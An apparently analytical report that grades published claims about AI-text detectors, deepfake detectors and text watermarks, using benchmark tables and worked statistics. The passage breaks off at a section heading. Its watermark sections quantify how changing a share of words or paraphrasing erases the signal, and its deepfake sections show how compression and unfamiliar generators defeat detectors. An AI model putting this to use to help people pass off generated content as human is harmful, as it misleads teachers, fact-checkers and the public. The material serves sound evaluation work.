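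Second-language writers may also be more likely to have an AI correct their drafts, which can now get their work flagged instead of preventing it. *AI Text Detectors and the Misclassification of Slightly Polished Arabic Text* (2025) found that Originality.ai was 96% accurate on Arabic articles, with a false positive rate of 8%. After Mistral or Gemma 3 had lightly polished human articles, the detector flagged 88% of them. Some rules allow such polishing, but a teacher who sees only the detector's result cannot tell a polished essay from a generated one.

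### What a flag means among 10,000 essays

The last check requires an estimate of the share of essays that AI wrote. Turnitin's 2023 figures suggest that one in ten is realistic. If its detector caught 97% of AI papers and wrongly flagged at most 1% of human ones, between 9% and 10% of submissions were mainly or partly AI-written. Some of the students who submitted them had permission to use AI, and the share today could be much higher. Suppose a university checks 10,000 essays and AI wrote 1,000 of them.

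| Detection rate | False positive rate | Right flags | Wrong flags | Flags that are right |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 26% | 9% | 260 | 810 | 24% |
| 90% | 1% | 900 | 90 | 91% |
| 90% | 0.01% | 900 | About 1 | 99.9% |

The first row uses OpenAI's figures for its 2023 classifier. The classifier flagged AI essays almost three times as often as human ones, but three out of four flagged students would have been innocent, so it was useless for accusations. The second row uses figures close to those Turnitin claims, and the third uses figures close to those Pangram has achieved in some outside tests.

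Most of the improvement from one row to the next comes from a lower false positive rate. Raising the detection rate in the second row from 90% to 100% would add 100 correct flags but leave all 90 wrong ones. Lowering the false positive rate from 1% to 0.01% would remove 89 of them.

The share of flags that are right also depends on how many of the checked essays are AI-written. If a teacher used the detector in the second row only on essays that already looked suspicious, and half of those were AI-written, about 99% of the flags would be right. Teachers therefore have good reason to look for other evidence first, such as drafts or invented references, provided that this evidence separates AI-written essays from human-written ones.

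Over 40 essays, a student who never uses AI has a 33% chance of being wrongly flagged at least once if the detector's false positive rate is 1%, and a 0.4% chance if the rate is 0.01%. These figures assume that errors are independent. In practice, errors probably fall more often on students whose style resembles AI writing, so fewer students would be wrongly flagged, but some of them would face several accusations.

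To verify a claimed false positive rate of 1 in 10,000 with 95% confidence, a tester needs about 30,000 human-written texts, even if the detector makes no mistakes on them. The largest outside check of Pangram so far, by Visokay and colleagues on old web pages, used fewer.

### Which claims held

| Claim | Grade | Text and evidence |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI (January 2023): its classifier is "not fully reliable" | Held | Low detection rates in OpenAI's test and an outside one |
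| Turnitin (February 2023): 97% detected, under 1% false positives | Cannot be scored | Only the company's own tests |
| Workado (2023–2024): 98% accurate | Failed | At best 74.5% on non-academic text |
| GPTZero (2026): 99.76% accurate | Held under stated conditions | Unedited English passages of a few hundred words |
| Pangram (2025): near-zero false positives | Held under stated conditions | Passages of 50 words or more, counting only the "AI" label |
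| Pangram (2025): 99.98% of AI text detected | Cannot be scored | Outside samples are too small |

GPTZero's grade is based mainly on Epoch AI's test, in which GPTZero's May 2026 model made two errors on 792 human and plain AI passages, an accuracy of 99.7%. GPTZero's accuracy claim would fail for style imitations, because the model missed about a tenth of them, and would have failed badly for humanized text in 2025.

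Pangram's detection claim is more precise than anyone outside the company can confirm. In Jabarian and Imas's test, the mid-2025 version missed 1–3% of the AI texts at the fixed threshold, but the claim is about a later version. Pangram 3.3.2 caught every plain passage in Epoch AI's test, but the sample was too small to show whether the detection rate is 99% or 99.98%.

Originality.ai has the least consistent record of the three. It was 97.5% accurate on the same human and plain AI passages from Epoch AI, and most of its errors were human passages labeled as AI. A school that wants to use it should first run it on a few thousand essays its own students wrote before ChatGPT was released, and use the results to set the threshold for flagging an essay.

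## Predictions and claims about deepfake detectors

The best text detectors now come close to their advertised accuracy on ordinary AI text. Detectors for fake video, images and sound have a longer history and a worse record.

### The blinking test

In June 2018 Siwei Lyu's group at the University at Albany released one of the first methods for exposing face-swap videos. Li, Chang and Lyu (2018) noticed in *In Ictu Oculi* that the people in these videos hardly ever blinked, because the software of the time learned a face from photographs, which rarely show closed eyes. A person at rest blinks about 17 times a minute, for a few tenths of a second at most, so the researchers estimated that a random snapshot has a 7.5% chance of catching a blink. The share of online pictures that show closed eyes is lower still, because people seldom post them.

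Li and colleagues' program finds the face in each frame, rotates and scales it to a standard position, crops the eyes and classifies them as open or closed. It also uses the preceding frames, since a blink lasts several frames. On genuine videos, it distinguished open eyes from closed ones with an AUROC of 0.99. Li and colleagues also made 49 face-swap videos but reported no detection rate for them. In an article for general readers, Lyu put the detection rate at over 95%. The published test can't confirm that figure, because it measured how well the program recognised closed eyes, not how well it detected fakes.

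Missing blinks were also a weak clue in short clips. If blinks come at random moments, a person at rest goes six seconds without blinking about 18% of the time, but 30 seconds only 0.02% of the time. People blink far less when they read, about 4.5 times a minute, and Li and colleagues noted that many filmed politicians are probably reading. At that rate, about one in ten genuine 30-second clips would contain no blinks.

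Lyu warned in the same article that "blinking can be added to deepfake videos" by training on pictures of closed eyes or on video. That forecast came true within weeks. *Top AI researchers race to detect 'deepfake' videos* (Harwell, 2019), a Washington Post story, reports that two weeks later a deepfake maker emailed Lyu to say that the latest fakes had solved the problem. A magazine story quoted in *Detecting Fake Videos* (Schneier, 2018) says that anonymous emails arrived after "a few weeks", with links to fakes that blinked more normally. These anecdotes show how fast some makers could fix the fault, but not how soon it disappeared from deepfakes in general.

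Other detectors looked for subtler signs of a living body. In November 2022 the chip maker Intel announced FakeCatcher, which looks for tiny changes in skin colour caused by blood flow, and claimed it was 96% accurate. The BBC tried it in July 2023 on about a dozen clips of Donald Trump and Joe Biden. FakeCatcher caught all but one of the fakes but also flagged several genuine clips, and the BBC explained that blood flow is harder to detect in pixelated video. A detector that is right 96% of the time should make about one mistake in 25 clips, so the claim looks doubtful for poor-quality video, although a dozen clips are too few to measure accuracy.

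### Forecasts from 2019 and 2020

Harwell interviewed several researchers in June 2019 about the threat of fakes in the coming US election. "We are outgunned," said Hany Farid, a digital-forensics expert at the University of California, Berkeley, who said people working on video synthesis outnumbered those working on detection "100 to 1". Farid gave no source for the ratio, and it does not predict how well detectors will work. Nasir Memon of New York University said, "I worked on detection for 15 years. It doesn't work." He was referring to videos shared on Facebook and WhatsApp, where he thought detection "may never work".

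Hao Li, a computer scientist at the University of Southern California who made deepfakes himself, gave the most precise date. According to Business Insider, he had expected "virtually undetectable" deepfakes in "a few years", which WBUR (2019) gives as two to three. On CNBC in September 2019, he said that "perfectly real" deepfakes were six to 12 months away. The popularity of Zao, a Chinese face-swapping app, had led him to "recalibrate". USC ICT's *Half A Year to a Year Away From ‘Perfectly Real’ Deepfakes* (2019) dates the broadcast to 20 September, so the 12 months ended on 20 September 2020. According to HotHardware's *'Perfectly Real' Deepfake Videos Could Be Just 6 Months Away*, he also made a stronger prediction in the interview, that soon there would be "no way that we can actually detect" deepfakes.

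A later experiment helps to check the first of these. In *DF26*, Shykula, Yermakov and colleagues (2026) showed people silent five-second clips, including some from Celeb-DF v2, a collection of face swaps published in 2020. People called 48% of those swaps fake, compared with about 25% of the genuine clips in the same part of the test. The swaps fooled people about half the time, but they did not yet look perfectly real. One collection may not represent the best work of 2020, though an app that anyone could use had prompted Li's forecast.

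The researchers John Sohrawardi and Matthew Wright, who were building a detector for journalists, were more hopeful in October 2020. In an article that Route Fifty ran as *In a Battle of AI Versus AI*, they wrote that journalists all over the world "could soon" be using such a tool, and everyone could "in a few years". The word "could" makes this prediction impossible to score, but such tools did arrive. *Deepfake-Eval-2024* (Chandra, Lee and colleagues, 2025) describes TrueMedia.org, a free detection service that journalists and fact-checkers began using in April 2024 and the general public in September. Sohrawardi and Wright had also admitted that even the best models "do poorly on videos found online", and this remained a problem.

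In *Deepfakes and the New AI-Generated Fake Media Creation-Detection Arms Race* (Scientific American, 2020), Lyu's group expected a long contest. They forecast deepfakes that would be "more realistic and harder to distinguish" and would go beyond swapped faces to whole heads, whole bodies and matching speech. They called on detection "to keep up the pace" but did not promise that it would. In *The Deepfake Detection Dilemma*, Leibowicz, McGregor and Ovadya (2021) thought the contest "will eventually end", when AI video no longer contains telltale flaws, but they set no date. Their dilemma is that wider access to a detector helps fact-checkers but also gives the makers of fakes more chances to learn how to evade it.

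### What a deepfake detector learns

Developers train a detector on clips labelled genuine or fake, and the network learns whatever features separate the two groups. Training does not favour features that all fakes share over quirks of the software that made the fakes in the training set.

*The DeepFake Detection Challenge (DFDC) Dataset* (Dolhansky, Bitton and colleagues, 2020) describes the most common face-swapping method of the time. One network reduces the faces of two people to a shared description of features such as pose and lighting. Two other networks, one for each person, learn to rebuild a face from this description. To make a swap, the program gives the description of the first person's face to the second person's network. It then pastes the resulting face, a small square image, into the original frame and blends the edges. This can leave a seam, a difference in sharpness or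 a jitter from frame to frame, and a detector can learn to recognize any of them. Video generated entirely from a written prompt has no pasted face, so a detector that relies on seams has little to detect.

Many of the traces are also faint. Harwell reports that high-definition fakes are often the easiest to catch, but that social media and messaging services compress videos, which removes critical clues. According to *WildAIGC-Bench* (2026), many standard tests of image detectors use clean files straight from the generator, so their results may not carry over to compressed pictures, screenshots or photographs of a screen. *Continuously Evolving Deepfake Detection* (2026) cites a benchmark by the identity-checking company Sumsub in which simple changes to picture quality defeated most openly available detectors.

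### Facebook's contest of 2020

Facebook, with Microsoft, the Partnership on AI and several universities, ran a contest that was the first large test of how well detectors perform on unfamiliar material. Dolhansky and colleagues filmed 3,426 paid actors in everyday settings and swapped the faces of 960 of them. They gave entrants 119,154 ten-second clips for training, 100,000 of them fake. The contest offered $1 million in prizes, and its 2,114 participants submitted more than 35,000 models.

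| | Public test | Hidden test |
|---|---|---|
| Clips | 4,000 | 10,000 |
| Share of fakes | Half | Half |
| Origin | Actors not in the training clips | Half new actors, half videos from the internet |
| Best accuracy | 82.56% | 65.18% |

The 17-point drop in accuracy doesn't measure how much any single model declined, because the figures, from Meta's *Deepfake Detection Challenge Results* (2020), belong to different models. Selim Seferbekov's entry won on the hidden clips but had ranked fourth on the public ones, and the runner-up had ranked 37th. Entrants could also see their public scores during the contest, and the best of thousands of scores on any one test is partly due to luck.

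The official ranking used log loss, a penalty that grows when a model is confident and wrong. A model that answers "50%" for every clip scores about 0.69. Seferbekov's model scored 0.20 on the clips of new actors and 0.66 on the videos from the internet. It handled new faces well when the fakes were made the same way as those it had trained on, but on outside videos its probabilities were barely more useful than answering "50%" every time. The best models could still rank the internet videos to some extent by how likely they were to be fake, reaching an AUROC of 0.734.

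The 65% figure is hard to interpret because Meta (2020) calls it "average precision" on another page. Each wrong answer adds at least 0.69 to the total loss, so an average loss of 0.20 on the actor clips means that the model was right on at least 71% of them. If 65% is its accuracy over all 10,000 clips, it was right on at most 59% of the internet videos.

In describing these results, Dolhansky and colleagues at Facebook emphasise that a detector trained only on their clips "can generalize" to real deepfakes, while the company, now Meta, calls detection "still very much an unsolved problem". An AUROC of 0.734 is consistent with both descriptions. It also counts against Li's second prediction, because detectors could still pick up some of the fakes online three months before his deadline.

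Dolhansky and colleagues also warned that fewer than one video in a million on a large platform may be a deepfake. At one in a million, a detector that catches 90% of deepfakes and wrongly flags 1% of genuine videos would flag about 11,000 genuine videos for every deepfake it caught. Such a detector is more useful to an investigator who already suspects a video than to a platform that scans every video.

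### Deepfakes collected from social media

Chandra and colleagues tested detectors on material that circulated in 2024 and that users of TrueMedia.org and X had flagged as possibly fake. The collection contains 45 hours of video, 56.5 hours of audio and 1,975 images, from 88 websites and in 52 languages. People often submitted items they couldn't judge, so both the fakes and the genuine items are probably harder to classify than average.

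For each medium, the group tested three openly available detectors on this material and compared the results with those on the data the detectors' developers had used. It then retrained the detectors on 60% of the new material and tested them on the rest. It also tested the December 2024 versions of 22 commercial models.

| AUROC | Open detectors, older test data | Open detectors, 2024 material | Best open detector after retraining | Best commercial model |
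|---|---|---|---|---|
| Video | 0.87–0.96 | 0.50–0.63 | 0.82 | 0.79 |
| Audio | 0.99–1.00 | 0.43–0.58 | 0.92 | 0.93 |
| Images | 0.94–0.99 | 0.52–0.56 | 0.73 | 0.90 |

The paper's summary reports that AUROC fell by 50% for video, and other authors often repeat that open detectors lost half their performance. The drop calculated from the paper's detailed video results is about 41%. Both percentages understate the loss, because an AUROC of 0.5 is equivalent to guessing. In the detailed results, the three video detectors lost about nine-tenths of their advantage over guessing.

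No commercial model reached 90% accuracy. The highest accuracies were 78% on video, 89% on audio and 82% on images. Of the pictures the best image model flagged as fake, 99% were fake, but it missed 29% of the fakes. The audio figure is probably too high because the labels partly depended on the products being tested. When labellers could not trace a recording's source, they called it fake only if they heard signs of fakery and at least two commercial detectors agreed.

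Chandra and colleagues estimate that human analysts are at least 90% accurate, which would make them more accurate than every product. But they base this estimate on how often their own labellers agreed with one another, and the labellers could have agreed on wrong answers.

Their error analysis separates errors caused by unfamiliar videos from errors caused by the detectors' design. Two open detectors were 21% less accurate on videos that seemed to come entirely from a generator such as OpenAI's Sora, because they had not seen such videos before. Retraining cut that gap to 5%. On videos that mixed real and fake faces, accuracy fell by 31%, and a gap of 17% remained after retraining. On videos with an altered object or body instead of an altered face, the gap grew from 17% to 35% after retraining. Retraining doesn't change the design of most of these detectors, which look for a fake face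 throughout the clip.

Ordinary editing also made fake audio harder to detect. Even after retraining, the audio detectors were 18% less accurate on clips with background music, mostly because they missed more fakes. People often add music to videos even when they aren't trying to hide anything.

### How well people do unaided

A 2024 review by Alexander Diel and colleagues pooled 56 studies of people's ability to recognise deepfakes. Shykula and colleagues cite it as evidence that people do little better than chance on AI-generated video, and describe their own results in the same way. Their results are somewhat better than that. An estimated 118 students, most of them at technical universities, judged sets of 30 silent five-second clips, half of them fake:

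| Source of the clips | Fakes called fake | Genuine clips called fake |
|---|---|---|
| Celeb-DF++ (face swaps and animated faces) | 74.5% | 24.5% |
| DeepSpeak v2 (face swaps, lip-sync and animated faces) | 69.8% | 27.2% |
| DF26 (entirely generated video, 2025–2026) | 52.6% | 24.0% |

The students did better than chance. They flagged 52.6% of the new fakes, more than twice the rate for genuine clips, and on equal numbers of each they would be right about 64% of the time. The more important result is the fall in the detection rate from 74.5% to 52.6% with almost no change in false alarms, because it shows that entirely generated videos are much harder for people to detect than face swaps.

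Results also varied widely between generators. The students caught 76.5% of the clips by Grok Imagine 1.0 but only 25.2% of those that LTX 2.3, an open model from March 2026, had made from a still image. They called genuine clips fake almost as often, so LTX's clips were about as convincing as real footage. At least one generator could therefore make the "perfectly real" video Li had predicted, but five and a half years after his deadline and only in short clips without sound.

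*Eroding Trust in Real Speech* (2026) found that listeners had become more suspicious of genuine voice recordings. They accepted only 64.1% of them as real, down from 72.7% in earlier results. They identified 71.2% of fake recordings, almost the same as the earlier 72.9%, so the detection rate alone does not show this change.

Professionals also have trouble detecting synthetic speech. *Same Speaker, Not Human* (2026) tested forensic voice examiners, who compare recordings for criminal cases. They usually recognised speech from YourTTS, an open system from 2022, as synthetic, but found a 2024 version of the commercial service ElevenLabs harder, both in English and in Czech, the language of their casework. Some ElevenLabs recordings went unflagged and scored as high as genuine recordings for matching the real speaker's voice.

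### Detectors against the generators of 2026

Shykula and colleagues used seven recent generators, including Google's Veo 3.1 and Kling 3.0, to make 2,420 video clips of people speaking in public, and matched them to 271 genuine clips. They removed the sound, set every clip to the same length and resolution, and left out any with captions or logos, so that detectors could not rely on such differences. They ran nine openly available detectors, all trained on a 2019 collection of altered faces. The detectors' AUROCs ranged from 0.76 to 0.94 on Celeb-DF++ and from 0.44 to 0.70 on the new clips.

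Some individual results were far below 0.5. A detector called Effort had an AUROC of 0.14 on Grok's clips, which means that in about 86% of pairs of one genuine and one fake clip, it gave the genuine clip the higher fake score. Reversing its scores would raise the AUROC to 0.86. Nobody could have known in advance to reverse them, but the result shows that Grok's clips still differ from genuine ones in ways a program can measure, even though Effort scored the difference in the wrong direction.

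Retraining supports this explanation. Shykula and colleagues took the detector with the best average and trained it on clips from a single open generator, using only scenes of official statements. They tested it on interviews and on people talking to a camera. These are its AUROCs on the four commercial generators, none of which it had trained on:

| Training material | Grok Imagine 1.0 | Kling 3.0 | Veo 3.1 | Wan 2.6 |
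|---|---|---|---|---|
| Altered faces from 2019 | 0.67 | 0.71 | 0.77 | 0.88 |
| HunyuanVideo 1.5 | 0.97 | 0.70 | 0.96 | 0.93 |
| Wan 2.2 | 0.89 | 0.51 | 0.81 | 0.88 |
| LTX 2.3 | 0.75 | 0.66 | 0.73 | 0.74 |

Training on clips from HunyuanVideo almost solved the problem for Grok and Veo but didn't help with Kling. Training on clips from LTX made the detector worse on three of the four generators. New training data can therefore help a great deal, but a developer can't tell beforehand which generators it will help with.

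Another approach is to learn how one person moves. In 2019 Farid's team trained a system on hours of video of political leaders to recognise their habitual expressions and head movements. Sohrawardi and Wright thought such a method might work even on video of perfect quality. *ExposeAnyone* (2026) provides some support, as its person-specific method had an average AUROC of 0.94 on videos of three well-known people made with Sora 2, while earlier detectors failed. This approach needs footage of the person, however. Sam Gregory of the human-rights group Witness told Harwell that Farid's system would protect high-level leaders but not local politicians or journalists.

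*The Synthetic Media Shift* (Chrysidis, Papadopoulos and Papadopoulos, 2026) directly measured change over time for images. It ran the same unchanged tools on 10,866 AI images from posts on X that users had marked as misleading between 2023 and 2025, and on an equal number of genuine pictures that people had posted with false captions. The tools included two specialised detectors, RINE and B-Free, and two general AI models that can describe pictures, Gemma 3 and Grok.

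| Tool | AI images caught, early 2023 | AI images caught, late 2025 | Genuine images flagged, whole period |
|---|---|---|---|
| RINE | 74.7% | 39.3% | 30.5% |
| B-Free | 70.7% | 41.7% | 27.8% |
| Gemma 3 27B | 82.2% | 62.2% | 31.0% |
| Grok 4.1 Fast | 61.1% | 45.7% | 21.2% |

The tools stopped detecting the newer AI images, and by late 2025 RINE flagged AI images only slightly more often than genuine ones. False positives stayed roughly level throughout, so the decline did not come from the tools flagging fewer images of every kind. Gemma's lead may be partly artificial because Chrysidis and colleagues also used Gemma, together with the users' notes, to label the images. The collection contains only fakes that somebody noticed, and the tools might do even worse on fakes that nobody noticed.

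*Generalizable AI-Generated Image Detection with Embedding-Space Explanations* (2026) compares detectors on 33 generators. The detector B-Free was about 99% accurate on early versions of Stable Diffusion, 72% on OpenAI's GPT-Image-2 and 60% on GPT-Image-1.5. The best detector on GPT-Image-2 was about 76% accurate. Several detectors did better on GPT-Image-2 than on the version before it, so newer generators are not always harder to detect. These figures all use a fixed threshold, and a better threshold might recover some of the lost accuracy, as it did for Originality.ai on text.

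Cloned voices are the only area with current results for commercial detectors. *Neural Defend Ranks #1 in Global Audio Deepfake Detection Benchmark* (2026) reports scores from a leaderboard run by another company, Podonos. Of ten openly available detectors, the best scored 70.5% and the other nine between 47.6% and 62.9%. A commercial detector from Pella Research scored 95.8%. Neural Defend's product made about one-sixtieth as many errors as Pella's, which would put its score at about 99.9%. Neural Defend wrote the paper to advertise this result, but Pella's detector also scored far higher than any of the open ones. The ranking doesn't show how well either product works with background music or a poor phone line.

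### Grading the deepfake forecasts

| Claim | Grade | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Lyu (2018): makers of deepfakes can add blinking | Held | Blinking fakes reached him within weeks |
| Lyu (2018): over 95% of fakes detected by blinking | Cannot be scored | The published test measured eye state |
| Farid (2019): defenders outnumbered 100 to 1 | Cannot be scored | No count of researchers |
| Memon (2019): detection doesn't work on social media video | Held under stated conditions | Right for open detectors without retraining; the best commercial model was 78% accurate in 2024 |
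| Li (2019): "perfectly real" deepfakes by September 2020 | Failed | People could still tell many face swaps of that time |
| Li (2019): soon no way to detect deepfakes | Failed | Detectors still find traces in 2026 |
| Lyu's group (2020): deepfakes will become harder to distinguish | Held under stated conditions | Right for people, and for detectors without newer training data |
| Intel (2022): FakeCatcher is 96% accurate | Cannot be scored | The BBC's trial was too small |

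### Why deepfakes did not follow the course of AI text

Commercial detectors catch nearly all unedited text from the leading chatbots, while open detectors miss much of the newest video and imagery. Part of this gap arises because companies keep retraining their text detectors, whereas the nine video detectors in DF26 were trained on fakes from 2019. OpenAI's text detector from that year has become just as unreliable, as Jabarian and Imas found. The voice leaderboard suggests that commercial audio detectors may be improving as commercial text detectors have. DF26 included no commercial products, and the commercial video and image results in Deepfake-Eval-2024 are two years old, so neither shows whether commercial video and image detectors have caught up with current generators.

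Text and video detectors also differ in the material they receive. A student who pastes a chatbot's answer into an essay keeps every word, and so keeps all the evidence that a text detector uses. A video loses fine detail each time someone uploads, forwards or re-records it. Fact-checkers therefore seldom receive a video unaltered, whereas teachers often receive unaltered text.

Text detectors also work better on new models than video detectors do. Pangram, for example, recognised text from chatbots it had not been trained on. Video generators seem to share fewer traces, since the detector trained on HunyuanVideo recognised videos from Veo but not from Kling. Developers train these generators largely to reproduce recordings, so their videos may have no equivalent of a chatbot's favourite phrases. This is a conjecture, since no experiment has compared text and video directly.

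Finally, many real-world deepfakes are real recordings that have been partly altered, for example by changing a speaker's lips or one face in a crowd. They resemble a student's essay polished with AI more than one written entirely by AI. Text detectors also struggle with mixtures of human and AI writing, as Perrone and Romano's benchmark showed.

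## Claims about how strong text and image watermarks would be

Claims about watermarks have been more exact than claims about detectors because a watermark's developer chooses the signal. The developer can calculate in advance how much text a checker will need and how often human writing will match the signal by chance. The mathematics behind these claims has held up well, but the highest early estimates were too optimistic for much real text because they came from unedited passages in which the model had many words to choose from.

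### Aaronson's method: a key in place of chance

A language model writes one token at a time. It gives every token in its vocabulary a probability, and a program then draws the next token at random in line with those probabilities. In November 2022 the computer scientist Scott Aaronson, in *My AI Safety Lecture for UT Effective Altruism*, proposed replacing the random draw with numbers that only look random. He was working at OpenAI, which could do this on its own servers without touching the model. The method, which Aaronson, in *Theory and AI Alignment*, calls the Gumbel Softmax Scheme, has three steps:

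1. From a secret key and the last few tokens, the program computes a number r between 0 and 1 for each possible next token. The same key and tokens always give the same numbers.
2. It raises each r to the power 1/p, where p is the model's probability for that token, and picks the token with the highest result.
3. To check a text later, someone with the key recomputes r for every token in it and adds up the values of −ln(1 − r). An unusually high total indicates the watermark.

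Over all possible keys, a token with a probability of 10% still wins 10% of the time, so the output looks ordinary to a reader without the key. A checker with the key can see that the winning tokens tend to have high values of r. Each token in unmarked text adds 1 to the total on average. In marked text, a token chosen from k equally likely options adds an average of 1 + 1/2 + … + 1/k, which is 1.5 for two options. When only one token was possible, the average is 1, the same as in unmarked text, so that token provides no evidence of a watermark.

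The length that a checker needs therefore depends on how often the model had a choice. In this invented example, some tokens are a free choice between two equally likely words and the rest are forced:

| Tokens with a free choice | Average total for 200 marked tokens | Standard deviations above unmarked text | Tokens needed to reach four standard deviations |
|---|---|---|---|
| All | 300 | 7.1 | 64 |
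| Half | 250 | 3.5 | 256 |
| One in four | 225 | 1.8 | 1,024 |
| One in ten | 210 | 0.7 | 6,400 |

Halving the freedom quadruples the length. An estimate such as "detectable from 200 tokens" is incomplete unless it comes with the kind of text.

An OpenAI engineer had built a working prototype. Aaronson roughly estimated that "a few hundred tokens" would be enough for a reasonable signal. He expected the watermark to survive if someone added or deleted a few words or rearranged sentences, because the detection score depends only on short runs of tokens. He said OpenAI would not be able to detect text that another AI had paraphrased.

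### Kirchenbauer's method: a green list

Two months later, Kirchenbauer, Geiping and colleagues (2023), in *A Watermark for Large Language Models*, described a method that tilts the model's probabilities instead:

1. The preceding token seeds a random number generator, which divides the vocabulary into a green list, containing a share γ of all tokens, and a red list with the rest. Every new position in the text gets new lists.
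2. The program adds a constant δ to the score of every green token before it turns scores into probabilities. This multiplies a green token's odds against any red one by e^δ, which is about 7.4 when δ is 2.
3. It draws the next token at random from the new probabilities.
4. A checker rebuilds the lists and counts the green tokens. If a secret key helps to seed the generator, only someone with the key can do this.

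With δ at 2, a green word that was as likely as a red one is now chosen over it 88% of the time. A red word that had a 99% chance still has about 93%, so the method rarely forces an odd choice where only one word is right. But it changes the model's probabilities, and a larger δ makes the mark stronger and the prose worse. *AI Is Watermarking Its Own Words*, by the law firm ArentFox Schiff, criticises text watermarks in general because the model will sometimes choose a less precise word to fit the mark. That is a fair objection to green lists, but it applies much less to Aaronson's method, which on average leaves the probabilities unchanged.

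If G of the T tokens in a text are green, the checker calculates

z = (G − γT) / √(Tγ(1 − γ))

which is the number of standard deviations by which the green count exceeds what chance would produce. Suppose that a passage has 200 tokens, that the green list covers half the vocabulary, and that 70% of the tokens are green. An unmarked passage would have about 100 green tokens, with a standard deviation of about 7.1. This one has 140, so z is about 5.7. An unmarked passage would score that high by chance roughly once in 100 million times.

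The calculation treats every token as an independent trial, but tokens in real text depend on one another. If "Obama" happens to be green after "Barack", an article that repeats the name scores too high. Kirchenbauer and colleagues address this by counting each repeated phrase only once. *Watermarking Diffusion Language Models* found that the z test still produces more false positives than the formula predicts, so a developer should measure the false positive rate on a large collection of human text before quoting odds of one in millions.

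### Where SynthID-Text fits

*Scalable watermarking for identifying large language model outputs* (Dathathri, See and colleagues, 2024) describes Google DeepMind's SynthID-Text, which is closer to Aaronson's method. SynthID-Text keeps the model's probabilities and changes only how tokens are drawn from them. It draws several candidates for the next token and uses the key to score each one. It then compares them in pairs, as in a knockout tournament, with the higher-scoring candidate advancing.

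In a single round with two candidates, if two equally likely words score 1 and 0, the program draws the same word twice half the time and one of each the other half, so the higher-scoring word wins 75% of the time. More rounds with new scores add more evidence. Blopig's *Claude now watermarks its text* explains why the method adapts to how much choice there is between words: a word with a probability of 94% fills nearly every place in the tournament and wins whatever its score. Against a single rival with a higher score, that word would win a two-candidate round 88% of the time.

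Google has used the method in Gemini since 2024 and tested it on nearly 20 million live responses, according to *Watermarks Without Verification* (2026). The test compared users' ratings of watermarked and unwatermarked responses, so it provides good evidence about quality but none about how well the watermark survives editing. Anthropic's watermark for Claude builds on the same method.

### How editing weakens the signal

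Changing a word does more damage than the loss of that word's own signal. If the colour of each token depends on the h tokens before it, a position keeps its signal only when all h + 1 of those tokens are unchanged. When someone changes a share e of the words at random, the share of positions that survive is

(1 − e)^(h + 1)

and the average z shrinks in the same proportion. With e at 25% and h at 4, this is 0.75⁵, or about 24%. The other 76% of positions are green only half the time, like human text. In the example passage, the expected number of green tokens falls from 140 to about 109, and z falls from 5.7 to about 1.3. Nearly one unmarked passage in ten scores at least that high.

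| Words changed | z if colours never change | z if colours depend on one earlier word | z if colours depend on four earlier words |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 5.7 | 5.7 | 5.7 |
| 10% | 5.1 | 4.6 | 3.3 |
| 25% | 4.2 | 3.2 | 1.3 |
| 50% | 2.8 | 1.4 | 0.2 |

At a false positive rate of 1%, a passage counts as watermarked if its z-score is at least 2.3. By that standard, the watermark with fixed colours is still detectable after half the words change, but the one with a four-word window is undetectable in most passages after a quarter of the words change.

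Schemes differ in how many earlier tokens determine the green list. Kirchenbauer and colleagues used one in their experiments and advised against more than two or three for the simple version. They also designed a version in which the key selects one token from a longer run of earlier tokens, so that each change disturbs about one other position. *Watermarking Language Models for Many Adaptive Users* (2024) describes a variant with a single green list for the whole text.

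A fixed list resists editing best but is also the easiest to learn, because anyone with enough marked text can see which words are too common. With a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens, a complete table of the colours has 2.5 billion entries if they depend on one earlier token, and about 3 × 10²³ if they depend on four. Designers therefore have to trade resistance to editing against how hard the pattern is to learn.

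### Detection from a few dozen tokens

Kirchenbauer and colleagues claimed that their watermark could be detected from "as few as 25 tokens", or about 19 words. Their opening example has 36 tokens, and 28 of them are "green", meaning the watermark favours them. Nine would be expected by chance.

In their main, more demanding test, they had OPT-1.3B, a small open model, continue about 500 pieces of news-like web text for 200 tokens each. They classified a passage as watermarked only if z exceeded 4, a threshold that in theory wrongly flags three human texts in 100,000. With half the vocabulary green, they detected 98.4% of the watermarked passages when δ was 2 and 76.7% when δ was 1, which distorts the text less. They mostly missed passages in which the model had little choice of words, such as lists of dates or near-copies of text it had memorised.

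At the watermark strength with a 98.4% detection rate, about 80% of the tokens were green. A 25-token passage with that share has a z-score of about 3, which is enough for a false positive rate of 1% but below the researchers' threshold of 4, which takes about 45 tokens to reach. The claim that 25 tokens were enough for detection was reasonable for a strong watermark in free-flowing text, but not for typical text at the paper's very low error rate.

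Claims for SynthID-Text were more modest. Schneier (2024), in *Watermark for LLM-Generated Text*, wrote that the watermark becomes detectable at 200 tokens.

### OpenAI's 99.9% and its results two years later

In August 2024 the press learned that OpenAI had an unreleased text watermark. Internal documents described it as 99.9% effective, according to Tom's Hardware's *OpenAI has built a text watermarking method to detect ChatGPT-written content*. The figure was made public without a passage length or a false positive rate, so it fails the first two checks for a company's accuracy claim. OpenAI was less confident that the watermark would resist tampering. It wrote that workarounds made the watermark "trivial to circumvention by bad actors", as quoted in BetaNews' *OpenAI is developing a tool*.

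OpenAI introduced a text watermark called textGrain in October 2026 and published measurements of how often its detector found the mark. Its *Our approach to EU text provenance rules* describes text watermarks as "early technologies with significant limitations". Rijo (2026), in *OpenAI text watermark detection drops to 17% after 25% of words change*, reports the results, all at a target false positive rate of 1%. The detector found the mark in about 80% of 200-token passages about psychology and about 95% of 400-token ones. Detection was "substantially lower" in subjects with less freedom in word choice, such as mathematics.

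These rates allow a rough comparison with the theory. If scores vary as z does, a detection rate of 80% means the average 200-token passage scores about 3.2. Doubling the length should multiply that score by √2 and raise the detection rate to 98%. The actual rate was 95%, which suggests that the model has much less choice in some passages than in others, so extra length helps less with those.

A school would want a false positive rate below one in 100. On the same assumption, lowering it to one in 10,000 would cut detection to about 30% of the 200-token passages and 60% of the 400-token ones. A good detector may now do better than this watermark on unedited prose. Pangram made no errors on the plain AI and human passages in Epoch AI's test, although these were longer, at about 500 words.

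Another advantage of the watermark is that a chance match depends on the key and hardly at all on how a person writes. Someone writing in a second language should therefore be no more likely to match than anyone else, provided the checker handles repeated phrases properly.

### Why textGrain is harder to detect in predictable text

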